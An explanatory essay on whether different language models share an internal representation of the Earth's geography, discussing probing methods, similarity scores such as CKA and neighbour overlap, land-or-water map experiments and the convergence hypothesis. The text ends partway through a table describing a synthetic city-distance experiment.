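# Do different language models share one internal map of the Earth?

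## What the question means and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, and nearly everything it can do with geography comes from that training. Although nobody shows it a globe, its answers form a recognisable map of the world when someone asks it whether each point on a grid of latitudes and longitudes is land or water. A blog post from August 2025, *how does a blind model see the earth*, collected such maps from many models. Among the cruder ones, Qwen (from Alibaba), Gemma (from Google) and Mistral (from the French company of that name) all produced similar smooth blobs where the continents should be. The author began to suspect that an "Ideal Platonic Primitive Representation of The Globe" lay behind them.

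That suspicion can mean several things, some mild and some very bold, and it is easy to take evidence for a mild version as evidence for a bold one. We need some terms to tell the versions apart.

### From a place name to a list of numbers

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Most names are split into several tokens. In *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), 97 per cent of the names of places and historical figures run through a model called Pythia took more than one token.

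For each token, the model looks up a starting list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the list using the lists for earlier tokens, so in later layers the list for the last token of "Ouagadougou" can carry information about the whole name. The list at a given layer is called an activation. In Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. The model uses the final layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it answers "Land" or "Water" based on these probabilities.

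We can picture each activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Ten thousand place names make a cloud of ten thousand points, and if the cloud preserves the places' positions on Earth, the model has an internal map. Nobody can look at 4,096 dimensions, so researchers often compute the cloud's principal components. The first is the direction in which the cloud spreads most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. The first few can be plotted, but they need not have anything to do with geography. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) found that the first several components in the Llama-2 models separated kinds of thing, such as cities from landmarks.

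The more direct tool is the linear probe. A researcher takes places of known latitude and fits one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the true latitude; another set of weights does the same for longitude. The usual score for a probe is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. Quito, Cairo and Oslo lie near 0, 30 and 60 degrees north; a probe that puts them at 10, 30 and 50 makes squared errors of 200 in all, against 1,800 for always guessing the average, so $R^2 = 1 - 200/1{,}800 \approx 0.89$. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did about that well on places around the world. The score means something only on places that played no part in the fitting, because a probe with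 4,096 weights can fit 1,000 places perfectly even when the activations are random noise.

"Embedding" also has an older use. A static word embedding is a fixed list of numbers for each word, typically 300 of them, which an algorithm learns from the words that occur nearby. The list stays the same in every sentence, so "sharp", in Barenholtz's example, has the same numbers whether it describes a pain or a suit. No layers process the list, so any geography it contains must come from co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other.

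### Four things that "shared" can mean

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) criticizes researchers for saying that models converge without settling what exactly converges. The word "shared" is open to the same criticism because it doesn't specify what the models have in common.

The weakest claim is that two models give similar answers. Testing this requires only their outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, calls this functional similarity and contrasts it with representational similarity, which compares activations.

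A stronger claim is that position is decodable in each model, meaning that a separate probe fitted to each one recovers latitude and longitude. This shows that both models contain geographical information. But the procedure doesn't compare the models with each other, because each probe is fitted to only one of them.

A still stronger claim is that the models have the same geometry, so that a rotation or some other simple transformation maps the arrangement of places in one model onto the arrangement in the other. An internal map that matches across models in this way is a shared representation. The comparison has to ignore rotations, because the axes of a model's activation space are largely arbitrary, but ignoring too many other transformations can make it uninformative. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a measure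 that ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish any two representations that vary in at least as many independent directions as there are items. With 1,000 cities and 4,096 numbers for each, practically every model would match every other, and would also match noise. The paper settles on a measure that ignores rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale.

The strongest claim is that both models have the same structure and compute their answers from it in the same way, so that moving a town on either model's internal map would change that model's answers about the town to match the new location.

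These claims get progressively stronger, but a stronger claim does not strictly imply the weaker ones. Two models could arrange places identically and still answer differently if the later layers of one used the arrangement poorly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input, but the guarantee covers the information that a representation preserves, not how a model's own output layers use it.

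Two models can give the same answers with different internal geometries. For example, two models might classify four points on the equator as land or water. The points are at 60°W (Brazil), 30°W (the Atlantic), 0° (the Gulf of Guinea) and 30°E (central Africa). Model A represents each point by its longitude, as −60, −30, 0 or 30, and answers "land" when that number is more than 30 away from −15. Model B represents each point by four numbers that only identify it: (1,0,0,0) for Brazil, (0,1,0,0) for the Atlantic, and so on. It answers "land" when the first and last numbers add up to 1. Both models answer land, water, water, land. But in A, Brazil is 30 units from the Atlantic point and 90 from central Africa, while in B every two points are √2 apart, so no rotation or rescaling can turn one arrangement into the other.

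Model B also shows that a probe can decode longitude from a model that doesn't represent where the points lie relative to one another. A probe with the weights −60, −30, 0 and 30 gives the correct longitude for every tag. Testing it on a fifth point would reveal the problem, because B has no tag for that point. The problem is harder to detect when the tags stand for countries instead of points. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the case of a model that has only a tag for each country. A probe could then place every town at the centre of its country, including towns it wasn't trained on, even though only the probe would contain the geometry.

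One might object that nobody would build a network like B. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that the freedom it exploits is quite general, at least in networks simple enough to analyse completely. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ to get its hidden activations, and multiplies those by $W_2$ to get its output. Slip in any invertible matrix $Q$ together with its inverse and

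$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1,$$

so the output stays as it was while the hidden activations take up a new arrangement. In one demonstration the hidden points for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, and the network still gives each item its correct place in a hierarchy. Another of their results pulls the other way. Networks that keep working when small random disturbances hit their weights lose most of this freedom, and the task then largely fixes which items lie near which. Large language models are neither linear nor two layers deep, and it is not obvious which of the two results is the better guide to them. Similar land-or-water maps, at any rate, cannot settle the matter from outside.

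### Two scores for a match

Researchers mostly compare geometries with two scores, neighbour overlap and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both compare the relations among items in one model with the relations among those items in the other, so neither requires lining up the models' dimensions.

Suppose two models hold a single number for each of six cities:

| City | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
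| Lisbon | −11 | −11 |
| Madrid | −9 | −9 |
| Alexandria | −1 | 9 |
| Cairo | 1 | 11 |
| Osaka | 9 | −1 |
| Tokyo | 11 | 1 |

Model A has the cities in their true order from west to east. Model B has put Japan between Spain and Egypt.

Neighbour overlap is the share of an item's nearest neighbours in one model that are also its nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all the items:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \right|.$$

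Here $m$ is the number of items and $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A. A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both models, and 0 means no item has any in common. With $k=1$ the six cities score 1, since both models pair Lisbon with Madrid, Alexandria with Cairo and Osaka with Tokyo. With $k=2$ the score drops to 0.5, because the second neighbour differs every time. Two unrelated arrangements agree on a fraction $k/(m-1)$ of neighbours on average, which is 0.2 for one neighbour among six cities but about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used ten neighbours among 1,024 items to compare language models with vision models, and proposed that neural networks are converging on a common representation of reality.

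CKA takes in every pair of items. For each model one first shifts the activations so that they average zero (the toy numbers already do), then writes down a table of similarities, in which the entry for two cities is the product of their numbers or, for longer lists, the sum of the products position by position. Lisbon and Tokyo get −11 × 11 = −121 in model A and −11 × 1 = −11 in model B. Calling the two tables $K$ and $L$,

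$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this score as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1, and for the six cities it is 42,436 / 164,836, or about 0.26. Doubling all of model B's numbers, or reversing their signs so that east and west change places, would not change the score.

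So the same pair of models scores perfectly on neighbour overlap and badly on CKA, and both scores are correct. With a small $k$, neighbour overlap measures only which cities are next to each other, not where those pairs of cities are relative to one another, while CKA gives distant pairs plenty of weight. The two scores can differ even when no continents are misplaced. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plato to Aristotle* that changing all the distances while keeping their order, for example by replacing each with its square root, leaves every neighbour set intact but can still lower CKA. They call one criterion stronger than another when every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. In their ordering, agreement on all distances is the strongest criterion and agreement on neighbours is among the weakest.

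Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour overlap partly because CKA had shown them only a very weak trend. They argued that the precise similarity of unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That seems fair for concepts in general, but it applies poorly to a globe, where the distance from Lisbon to Tokyo is as much a part of the map as the distance from Lisbon to Madrid. A claim that two models have the same map of the Earth should hold under CKA or under neighbour overlap at many values of $k$, since *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that identical representations have the same neighbourhoods at every scale.

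### Which sense of "world model"

People who argue over whether language models contain a world model often mean different things by the term. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses it for a compressed model of how the states of the physical world change. Research on agents that learn by trial and error uses it similarly, for a model that predicts the results of an action. A map of the continents is static, so it is not a world model in either sense.

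Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) leave change and action out of their definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They say a network contains a world model when a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover a simplified description of the world from the network's internal state. Accurate predictions alone are not enough. A lookup table could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but they see no use in saying that it models the game. Because their basic definition includes trivial cases, they add conditions. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function could have recovered the same description directly from the input. It is "emergent" if the output does not already contain the description, and "causal" if the output depends on it.

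Their condition on learning matters a great deal in geography. A land-or-water question states the latitude and longitude, so a probe that recovered them from the activations would show little more than that the model can read numbers. Place names contain no coordinates, so they are a better test, but Li and colleagues warn that word co-occurrence statistics may already contain a rough linear map. Barenholtz goes further and argues that decodability alone is not enough to distinguish a representation of the world from fixed associations between words.

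Establishing the causal condition requires an intervention. The standard example is a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations, altered that representation, and saw the network's moves change to suit the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites this result as evidence that the network relies on its internal board.

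Philosophers tend to set a stricter standard. An activation that rises with latitude will also rise with the coldness of winters, and correlation cannot determine which of the two it represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue from such cases that alignment between models does not reveal what the models represent, and that researchers must examine the role an internal state plays in the model's processing. The question about maps of the Earth does not require a full theory of content, but it does require examining that role. An internal map, for this question, must be a static arrangement of places that preserves their positions and is not already given in the prompt, and the model's answers must depend on it. Only if models have such arrangements could a match between them explain why the land-or-water maps look alike.

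There are four proposed explanations for the resemblance. The convergence view is that capable models approach a common representation because all their data reflects the same reality. The text-statistics view is that the names of nearby places appear in similar contexts, so any system fitted to those patterns inherits a rough map. The shared-documents view is that developers trained the models on many of the same encyclopedia articles and coordinate tables, so the models reproduce the same facts with the same gaps. The coarse-learner view is that any system too limited to draw a coastline averages away the fine detail, and the blurred maps look alike because they are all averages of the same true map. This last explanation does not require the models to have common internals.

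## The world maps obtained by asking about land and water

In the August 2025 experiment, henry, a writer on the forum LessWrong, asked about one point at a time. A model can draw a map on request, but henry expected such a drawing to be a caricature with little connection to the model's knowledge of particular places. The prompt told the model to reply "Land" if a location was over land, "Water" if it was over water, and nothing else, and then gave a latitude and a longitude. henry sent each question separately, so the prompt did not include the model's answers for neighbouring points.

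### From a reply to a pixel

Most of the maps have one pixel for every 2 degrees of latitude and longitude, so each model answers 90 × 180 = 16,200 questions. A pixel on the equator covers a square about 220 km on a side. A pixel at 60 degrees north is as tall but half as wide, so the polar regions take up a much larger share of the map than of the planet.

The shade of a pixel comes from the model's probabilities for the two replies:

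$$p = \frac{P(\text{Land})}{P(\text{Land}) + P(\text{Water})}.$$

If a model gives "Land" a probability of 0.6, "Water" 0.2 and all other replies 0.2, the pixel's value is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The division discards the probability of other replies, so probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 0.75, even though a model with those probabilities is barely following the instruction.

Some companies do not release these probabilities. Willison (2025) explains that henry asked their models each question four times, with replies sampled in proportion to the model's probabilities, and used the share of "Land" replies. Four replies allow only five shades, and the results are noisy. Where a model is evenly split, all four replies will agree one time in eight, making the pixel look completely certain. Claude Opus was so expensive that henry asked it only once per point, so each pixel shows either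 land or water with no shades between. The project cost henry about $100, and most runs took around 20 minutes.

### From all land to coastlines

The maps improve with size most clearly in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, where size means the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The 500-million-parameter model answered "Land" everywhere. The 1.5-billion-parameter model put land in the north-east of the map and not much in the south-west, which is a fair first approximation of the Earth. At 7 billion parameters, rough versions of America and Oceania had separated from Eurasia, with smooth boundaries. Africa and South America became recognisable in the next model up, and the largest models had sharper edges. A reader noticed that the 72-billion-parameter map was mostly right but had an enormous Australia.

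One of the middle maps also contains a cross along the points whose latitude and longitude are the same number, such as 30° N, 30° E. No coast or mountain range follows those lines, so the repeated number in the prompt must have affected the answer. At least part of the map therefore reflects how the model handles digits.

Results from the other families were less orderly. The Mistral models drew similar shapes but were confident in very different places. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters produced what the author considered the best western hemisphere up to that point in the survey, but the newer Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, did worse than the older 70-billion-parameter Llama. The author likened one of the Gemma maps to a ringworld. Grok did very well. xAI had trained it on images as well as text, but the author doubted that this helped with questions about bare coordinates. GPT-4.1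 was so accurate that the author suspected OpenAI had trained it on synthetic geographic data, but GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model of that generation, did not produce a recognizable map. The Claude and Gemini maps are hard to judge because of the sampling. Gemini 1.5 Flash was only somewhat better than Gemma 27B, and a Gemini run with eight replies per point was no smoother than the runs with four. Willison considered Gemini 2.5 Flash one of the better results, with clear outlines of the inhabited continents.

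Further training of the same base model had very uneven effects. A version of Qwen 2.5 specialised for programming drew a much worse map than its general-purpose sibling. DeepSeek's Prover, which specialises in mathematical proofs, drew practically the same map as DeepSeek-V3, on which it is based. Hermes, an outside group's retrained version of Llama 405B, kept the geography and became more confident. The chat version of one GPT model differed so much from the standard version that the author asked readers for explanations. One reader answered that it looked like a photograph after someone had turned up the contrast and then adjusted the brightness. In symbols, the new pixel $p'$ would depend on the old one by

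$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $b$ greater than 1 raises the contrast and $a$ greater than 0 adds land everywhere. If that is right, the two maps rank all 16,200 points in the same order from most to least land-like, and they contain the same geography even though they look quite different. Nobody checked, although the ranks would have been easy to compare.

The loss in the programming version of Qwen seems real, and Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) measured a similar one in *GPSBench*, a set of 57,800 questions about coordinates and places. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further on these questions. It got better at several kinds of geometry, but its accuracy at grouping cities by continent fell from 99.7 to 74.5 per cent, even though the training had included that task. A poor map from a retrained model is therefore weak evidence about what its base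 model had learned.

### The suspicion of a primitive globe

Near the end of the post, the author tentatively suggested that models might share a primitive globe. The evidence was the maps from Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, but none from Llama, GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, along with several quite different experiments that remained unpublished. Two pictures illustrated the idea, one a blobby set of continents and the other a still simpler version for smaller models. The author limited the claim to how the globe looks when models are queried by coordinates, and added that the representations of weaker models obviously diverge. The author left open how a model organises its geographic knowledge internally and promised more on the subject, but two months later henry's LessWrong page listed no sequel.

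A reader asked whether the maps came simply from geographic data in the training text. In reply, henry said that the exact question is very unlikely to appear there, so the models must hold some general-purpose map that they can put to new uses. The reply also pointed to the shape of the errors. Training text mentions populated places far more often than empty ones, so a model that had only memorised locations should produce spikes of land around cities. The small models instead produce large, smooth ellipses. From this henry inferred compression, an internal notion of geographical distance, and a tendency to pick out continents as natural units.

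The first inference seems right to me only about what it rules out. The ellipses do rule out a bare list of cities with water everywhere else.

These maps do not show that the model measures distance on the globe. A prompt with coordinates contains two numbers, and any smooth function of two numbers gives similar outputs for 12° E, 13° E and 14° E, whether or not the model has anything like an internal map.

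One reader wondered whether what3words, which labels every small square of the Earth with three arbitrary words, might suit a language model better than numerical coordinates. Another objected that if 12° E and 14° E are land at some latitude, then 13° E very probably is too, whereas a square's three words give no information about the square next to it. A third reader had tried what3words with GPT-5, which concluded, even with web search, that an address in Westminster was probably at sea.

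Several readers doubted that the models needed a map. One listed public tables of coordinates that the training text might include, such as GeoNames and OpenStreetMap, and asked how elliptical blobs could be evidence of a concept of distance. Another expected the models to work from the coordinates in Wikipedia articles, and suggested testing them on a grid with unusual spacing, such as every 7 degrees. This may not help, since a model that fills in between memorised points would handle an odd grid as well as one with a map. A more promising suggestion was to have the same model draw the world as a graphic and check whether its mistakes match those in the land-or-water map. Matching mistakes would suggest that the model uses the same stored geography for both tasks.

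### What the design leaves open

The author chose not to score the maps because grading would distract from looking at them. Willison liked the test for a similar reason: anyone can compare two models at a glance. That is fine for a survey of curiosities, but the claim that models share a globe depends on how closely their maps resemble each other, and two maps of the Earth will resemble each other to the extent that both are right. If two models each classify 85 per cent of points correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75 per cent, of all points. Only agreement beyond that indicates shared errors, and it is hard to judge by eye.

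Judging the maps by eye can also make particular mistakes seem more significant than they are. A reader found it odd that many models draw New Zealand as a separate landmass but attach Madagascar to Africa. The channel between Madagascar and Africa is about 400 km wide at its narrowest, or two pixels, while New Zealand is at least 1,500 km from Australia. Any model with a slightly blurred map would therefore produce both results.

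Nearly all the models had also been trained further to follow instructions. The author avoided base models, which only continue text, because a fair comparison was hard to set up. The map could change a lot between versions of the same base model, so this later training may explain some of the similarities and differences between families.

A bad land-or-water map could reflect a weakness in geographic knowledge or in working with coordinates. A person who can draw the world from memory may not know what lies at 15° S, 40° W, and one reader argued that the maps underestimate the models for this reason. Another reader had asked GPT-4 in March 2023 to draw individual countries with a simple graphics library, and its pictures of New Zealand and Britain suggested more geographic knowledge than the grid had shown. Truong and colleagues report separate figures for the two skills. GPT-5.1 scored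 84 per cent on calculations with coordinates and 72 per cent on questions that need knowledge of real places, while Mistral Large scored 54 and 73 per cent.

The nearest thing to a control is a reader's experiment with the Mandelbrot set. A complex number $c$ belongs to this set if the sequence that starts at 0 and repeatedly squares the last value and adds $c$ never runs off to infinity. The reader asked GPT-4o, point by point, whether $c$ was in the set, and made a picture from the probabilities of the replies 1 and 0. The picture consisted mostly of vertical bars, which lined up with the larger parts of the true shape. So even a model trained on the formula and many descriptions of the picture can fail to reproduce its blurred outline when someone queries it on a grid, which makes the blobby continents more impressive. But an earlier, slightly different prompt had given a picture that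 looked a bit better, and the reader had not kept that prompt, so it is unclear how much the wording mattered. For the land-or-water maps, the exact phrasing of the question was found to make little difference.

### Other questions put to coordinates

Nobody seems to have published the land-or-water grid for 2026 models, but researchers have asked models other questions about coordinates and scored the answers.

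In one *GPSBench* task, the model receives a coordinate and has to name the city there. Truong and colleagues found that 14 models got the country right 59 to 97 per cent of the time, the province 26 to 73 per cent, and the city only 1 to 23 per cent. Between the smallest of the four Qwen3 models, with 8 billion parameters, and the largest, with 235 billion, accuracy rose from 59 to 87 per cent on countries but only from 1.0 to 2.8 per cent on cities. This fits the maps from the Qwen 2.5 series, in which the continents improve long before any fine detail appears.

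When models gave the wrong place name, they often named a well-known city in the right region. For example, given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti, a town in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, the capital of the neighbouring state. This pattern somewhat resembles spikes around population centres, which henry did not find. The difference is probably due to the question, since a model asked for a name has to give one, and famous names are the most likely.

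Truong and colleagues also tested for memorisation by shifting the coordinates at random, with a typical shift of up to 1 km. Accuracy barely changed, and they concluded that the models rely on general geographic knowledge rather than memorised strings of digits. The conclusion holds for exact strings, but a model that had memorised a table of cities' coordinates to the nearest tenth of a degree and answered with the closest entry would also pass, because 1 km is less than a hundredth of a degree. Their other test is stronger evidence against memorisation. Given a city's name and latitude, the models supplied the longitude to within a tenth of a degree only 8 per cent of the time on average.

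The most recent results concern decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, much as the land-or-water method does with its two words. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models the coordinates of 2,000 inhabited places and asked for ratings of temperature, rainfall and other properties. They scored the ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model puts the places in the right order and about 0 when the order is unrelated to the true one. From coordinates alone, the models scored 0.82 to 0.88 for temperature and 0.70 to 0.75 for rainfall. For the brightness of lights at night, five of the six scored only 0.23 to 0.32, but place names raised all six to about 0.8.

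Wongso and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that temperature changes gradually across a continent, while a bright city may lie next to dark countryside. Most models therefore seem to produce only a coarse picture of the world from coordinates, and finer detail from place names. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 0.70 on night lights from coordinates alone. If its land-or-water map is equally detailed, the blobs may be a limitation of weaker models that is disappearing in newer ones.

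### Do the errors fall in the same places?

The best evidence on this comes from *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, in which Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average July temperature at 15,395 land points on a one-degree grid. They asked each question ten times, averaged the answers and compared them with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. Most models had a typical error of between 3 and 6 °C. The standard prompt included the country, region and city as well as the coordinates. Without these names, the error grew by 27 per cent on average, and Gemma 27B's rose from 4.5 to 7.1 °C.

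Four models from three developers made very similar mistakes about temperatures in the mountains. The table gives their average errors in °C, with positive numbers for answers that were too warm.

| Altitude | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS 120B | Mistral Small 3.1 | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 m | −0.1 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.8 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 10.6 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 12.8 |
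| Above 4,000 m | 9.5 | 5.7 | 12.8 | 9.2 |

Errors in the same mountains do not necessarily mean that language models share an internal climate map. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that physical climate models, which calculate the weather from equations and use no text, also have large errors there. Steep terrain is difficult for anything that works at a coarse resolution, so shared errors can come from the terrain itself.

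Outside the mountains, Mistral and Gemma, two of the three families that prompted the suspicion of a primitive globe, were both too warm across much of the northern middle latitudes and too cold in parts of the southern hemisphere. GPT-5 was too cold in central Asia and too warm in parts of the Sahara, and GPT-OSS erred in similar regions but sometimes in the opposite direction. These similarities are more interesting than those in the mountains because no obvious difficulty of terrain explains them. Again, though, they come from comparing the maps by eye, since the study gives no correlation between one model's errors and another's.

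In the same study, the researchers also asked how much each place had warmed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. Mistral Small gave nearly the same figure, about 0.8 °C, everywhere. GPT-5's answers varied from place to place but had almost no correlation with the real pattern. Writers often discuss global warming as a whole but seldom the July trend at a given point, so the models had learned the average warming without learning how it varies by location.

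The other two studies provide less evidence about shared errors. Truong and colleagues found that models named the right city for 15 per cent of coordinates in North America and 3 per cent in South Asia, but these are averages over all 14 models, which could have failed in quite different ways. In their terrain task, the model chooses between descriptions such as urban, coastal and desert. Nine models from five companies scored between 67 and 73 per cent, so they may well have missed the same questions. However, some of the errors could be due to flawed questions, because the coordinates of Brisbane appear in one printed example with the answer "coastal" and in another with the answer "urban". Wongso and colleagues measured whether errors cluster in space, but for each model separately and mainly in classifying photographs. None of the three studies covers the open ocean, which makes up most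 of the pixels in the land-or-water maps.

Even a high correlation between models might not mean that they share an internal map. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) compared how well models know the vocabulary of each country and found that many models rank the countries similarly. The researchers warn that this does not establish a shared mechanism. When they switched from yes-or-no questions to multiple choice, a model's ranking often changed almost completely. The correlation between the two formats was 0.04 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Models can therefore produce similar rankings under one question format even when each model's ranking changes under another. The land-or-water maps all come from one question format, so they don't show whether a model's map would stay the same under a different one.

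## The view that models converge on a common representation

The convergence view holds that language models represent the Earth in similar ways because they learn from text about the same planet, much as two surveyors can draw similar maps of an island without copying each other. Alibaba, Google and Mistral train on different collections of text, but what people write about places depends, directly or indirectly, on one arrangement of land and sea. A model that predicts this writing well has to capture the arrangement somehow, and on this view there are few good ways to do it.

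### One reality behind different data

The best-known version of this view is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues describe different kinds of data, such as a photograph of a scene and its caption, as products of the same underlying reality. A model trained only on photographs and one trained only on captions therefore learn from data about the same scenes. As the models improve, they capture more of that reality, so their representations should become more alike.

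Some of the evidence comes from vision models. Among 78 of them, those that could handle more tasks also had representations more similar to one another. Other researchers have joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another using only a simple fitted adapter, and the combined network still worked well. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the later layers have to use the representations produced by the other network's early layers.

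Language models also resemble vision models more as they get better at predicting text, but the highest neighbour-overlap score Huh and colleagues report is 0.16. This means that two models share an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" presents a mathematical argument about an idealised world in which every event has exactly one description and exactly one image. In that world, the descriptions of any two events occur together at the same rate as their images. Certain algorithms arrange items according to these rates, so they would produce the same arrangement from descriptions or images. The paper's closest example to a map is a colour chart. Arranging colours by how they occur together in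 text roughly matches how people perceive them, and so does arranging them by how they occur together in images.

Real text is not a one-to-one record of the world. Huh and colleagues accept that models cannot converge on information that one of them never receives. They found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models. By the same reasoning, language models' maps should agree more about Europe than about the southern Indian Ocean, because less has been written about the latter.

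### Three causes, applied to the globe

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence.

One argument for this view is the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A model that only had to name a city's continent could use a tag for each continent. Those tags wouldn't be enough to estimate a flight time or decide which of two cities is further north, but coordinates help with all three tasks. A language model has to handle many such tasks, because predicting the next word of arbitrary text can require any of them.

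*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) adds the condition that the tasks must together span the underlying structure of the data. If every sentence about a place concerned its winters or the length of its days, latitude would explain most of the text, and nothing would push different models to represent longitude the same way. Ordinary text also mentions time zones, borders and journeys, so text about cities plausibly meets the condition.

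The second cause is capacity. If there is a best representation, a large model is more likely to reach it than a small one. The Qwen 2.5 maps, which go from solid land to recognisable continents as the models grow, fit this well. But the same argument implies that small models should fall short in different ways. Huh and colleagues write that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". The resemblance among the cruder maps that made henry suspect a common globe is roughly the opposite pattern. A defender can reply that every model learns the broad outline first, but this is an extra assumption, and it is equally part of the coarse-learner view.

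Finally, training favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in bigger models. Storing cities' coordinates is simpler than storing the distance between every pair. For 5,075 cities, there are 12,875,275 distances, but a short formula can calculate them all from 10,150 numbers, a latitude and a longitude for each city.

However, there is more than one simple way to map the Earth. A model could represent cities by latitude and longitude on a flat rectangle, which is convenient for answering questions about coordinates. It could instead use three numbers to give each city's position on a sphere, which is better for distances because the sphere has no edge in the Pacific. No rotation or rescaling turns the rectangle into the sphere, so two models could both have simple, accurate maps that do not match.

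### Natural abstractions

Wentworth (2021) had already made a broader claim about human minds as well as machines in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It starts from the observation that the physical world "abstracts well": for most systems, the information that matters far from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. The hypothesis is that these summaries are natural, meaning that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same ones.

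A city's position is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, which Wentworth, in reply to a reader, described as information relevant to many different things in many different places. A city is complicated, but a pilot or a weather forecaster a thousand kilometres away can ignore nearly everything about it except where it is.

Wentworth also argued that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. Someone who has lived only on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two people who have the concept will not have versions of it that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. This is harder to accept for maps, because a map stretched by 1 or 2 per cent remains useful for almost everything.

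One reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished the claim that useful abstractions exist from the claim that they are unique. Only uniqueness would make two models match. Another reader gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island off their route and track its position against the stars as they sail. Anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, though it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators had just as much trouble understanding charts drawn from above. People can cross the same ocean using either method, so the ocean alone did not determine how they represented it.

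A later paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one agent to be able to translate another's internal variable into its own. The variable has to account for the relations between the parts of the world concerned, so that anyone who knows it learns nothing further about one part from another. It also has to be redundantly represented, so that no single part is needed to work it out. A town's position easily meets the second condition, because its weather, time zone and neighbours all indicate where it is, but it doesn't meet the first. Strasbourg's street names and school timetable, for example, are related even for someone who knows exactly where Strasbourg is, because both reflect the city being in France. Position combined with country, language and history would come closer to meeting both conditions, so models may share a map in which nationality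 distorts the distances.

Critics of natural abstractions often accept the convergence but explain it differently. *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes it almost entirely to similarities between the systems, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares it to the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which look alike because they faced similar pressures. On that account, the convergence is real but could disappear if the architecture or the training changed. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that AI systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. Latitude and longitude are examples of such instruments. These objections are hard to rule out for language models, which share a general design and are all trained on human writing.

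### Park's experiment with 5,075 cities

An ideal experiment for separating the effect of the world from the effects of text and design would use a chosen world and vary everything else. Park (2026) did part of this in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. The world consisted of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, each named with a random number so that the name contained no geography. A computer generated questions and answers from the cities' coordinates, but the training data never included the coordinates themselves. A typical training line is "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which means that the two cities are 769 units apart, with ten units to a degree.

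There were seven kinds of question, and Park first trained separate models on each.

| Task | Question | Arrangement of the cities inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline joining several cities? | Often a sheet |
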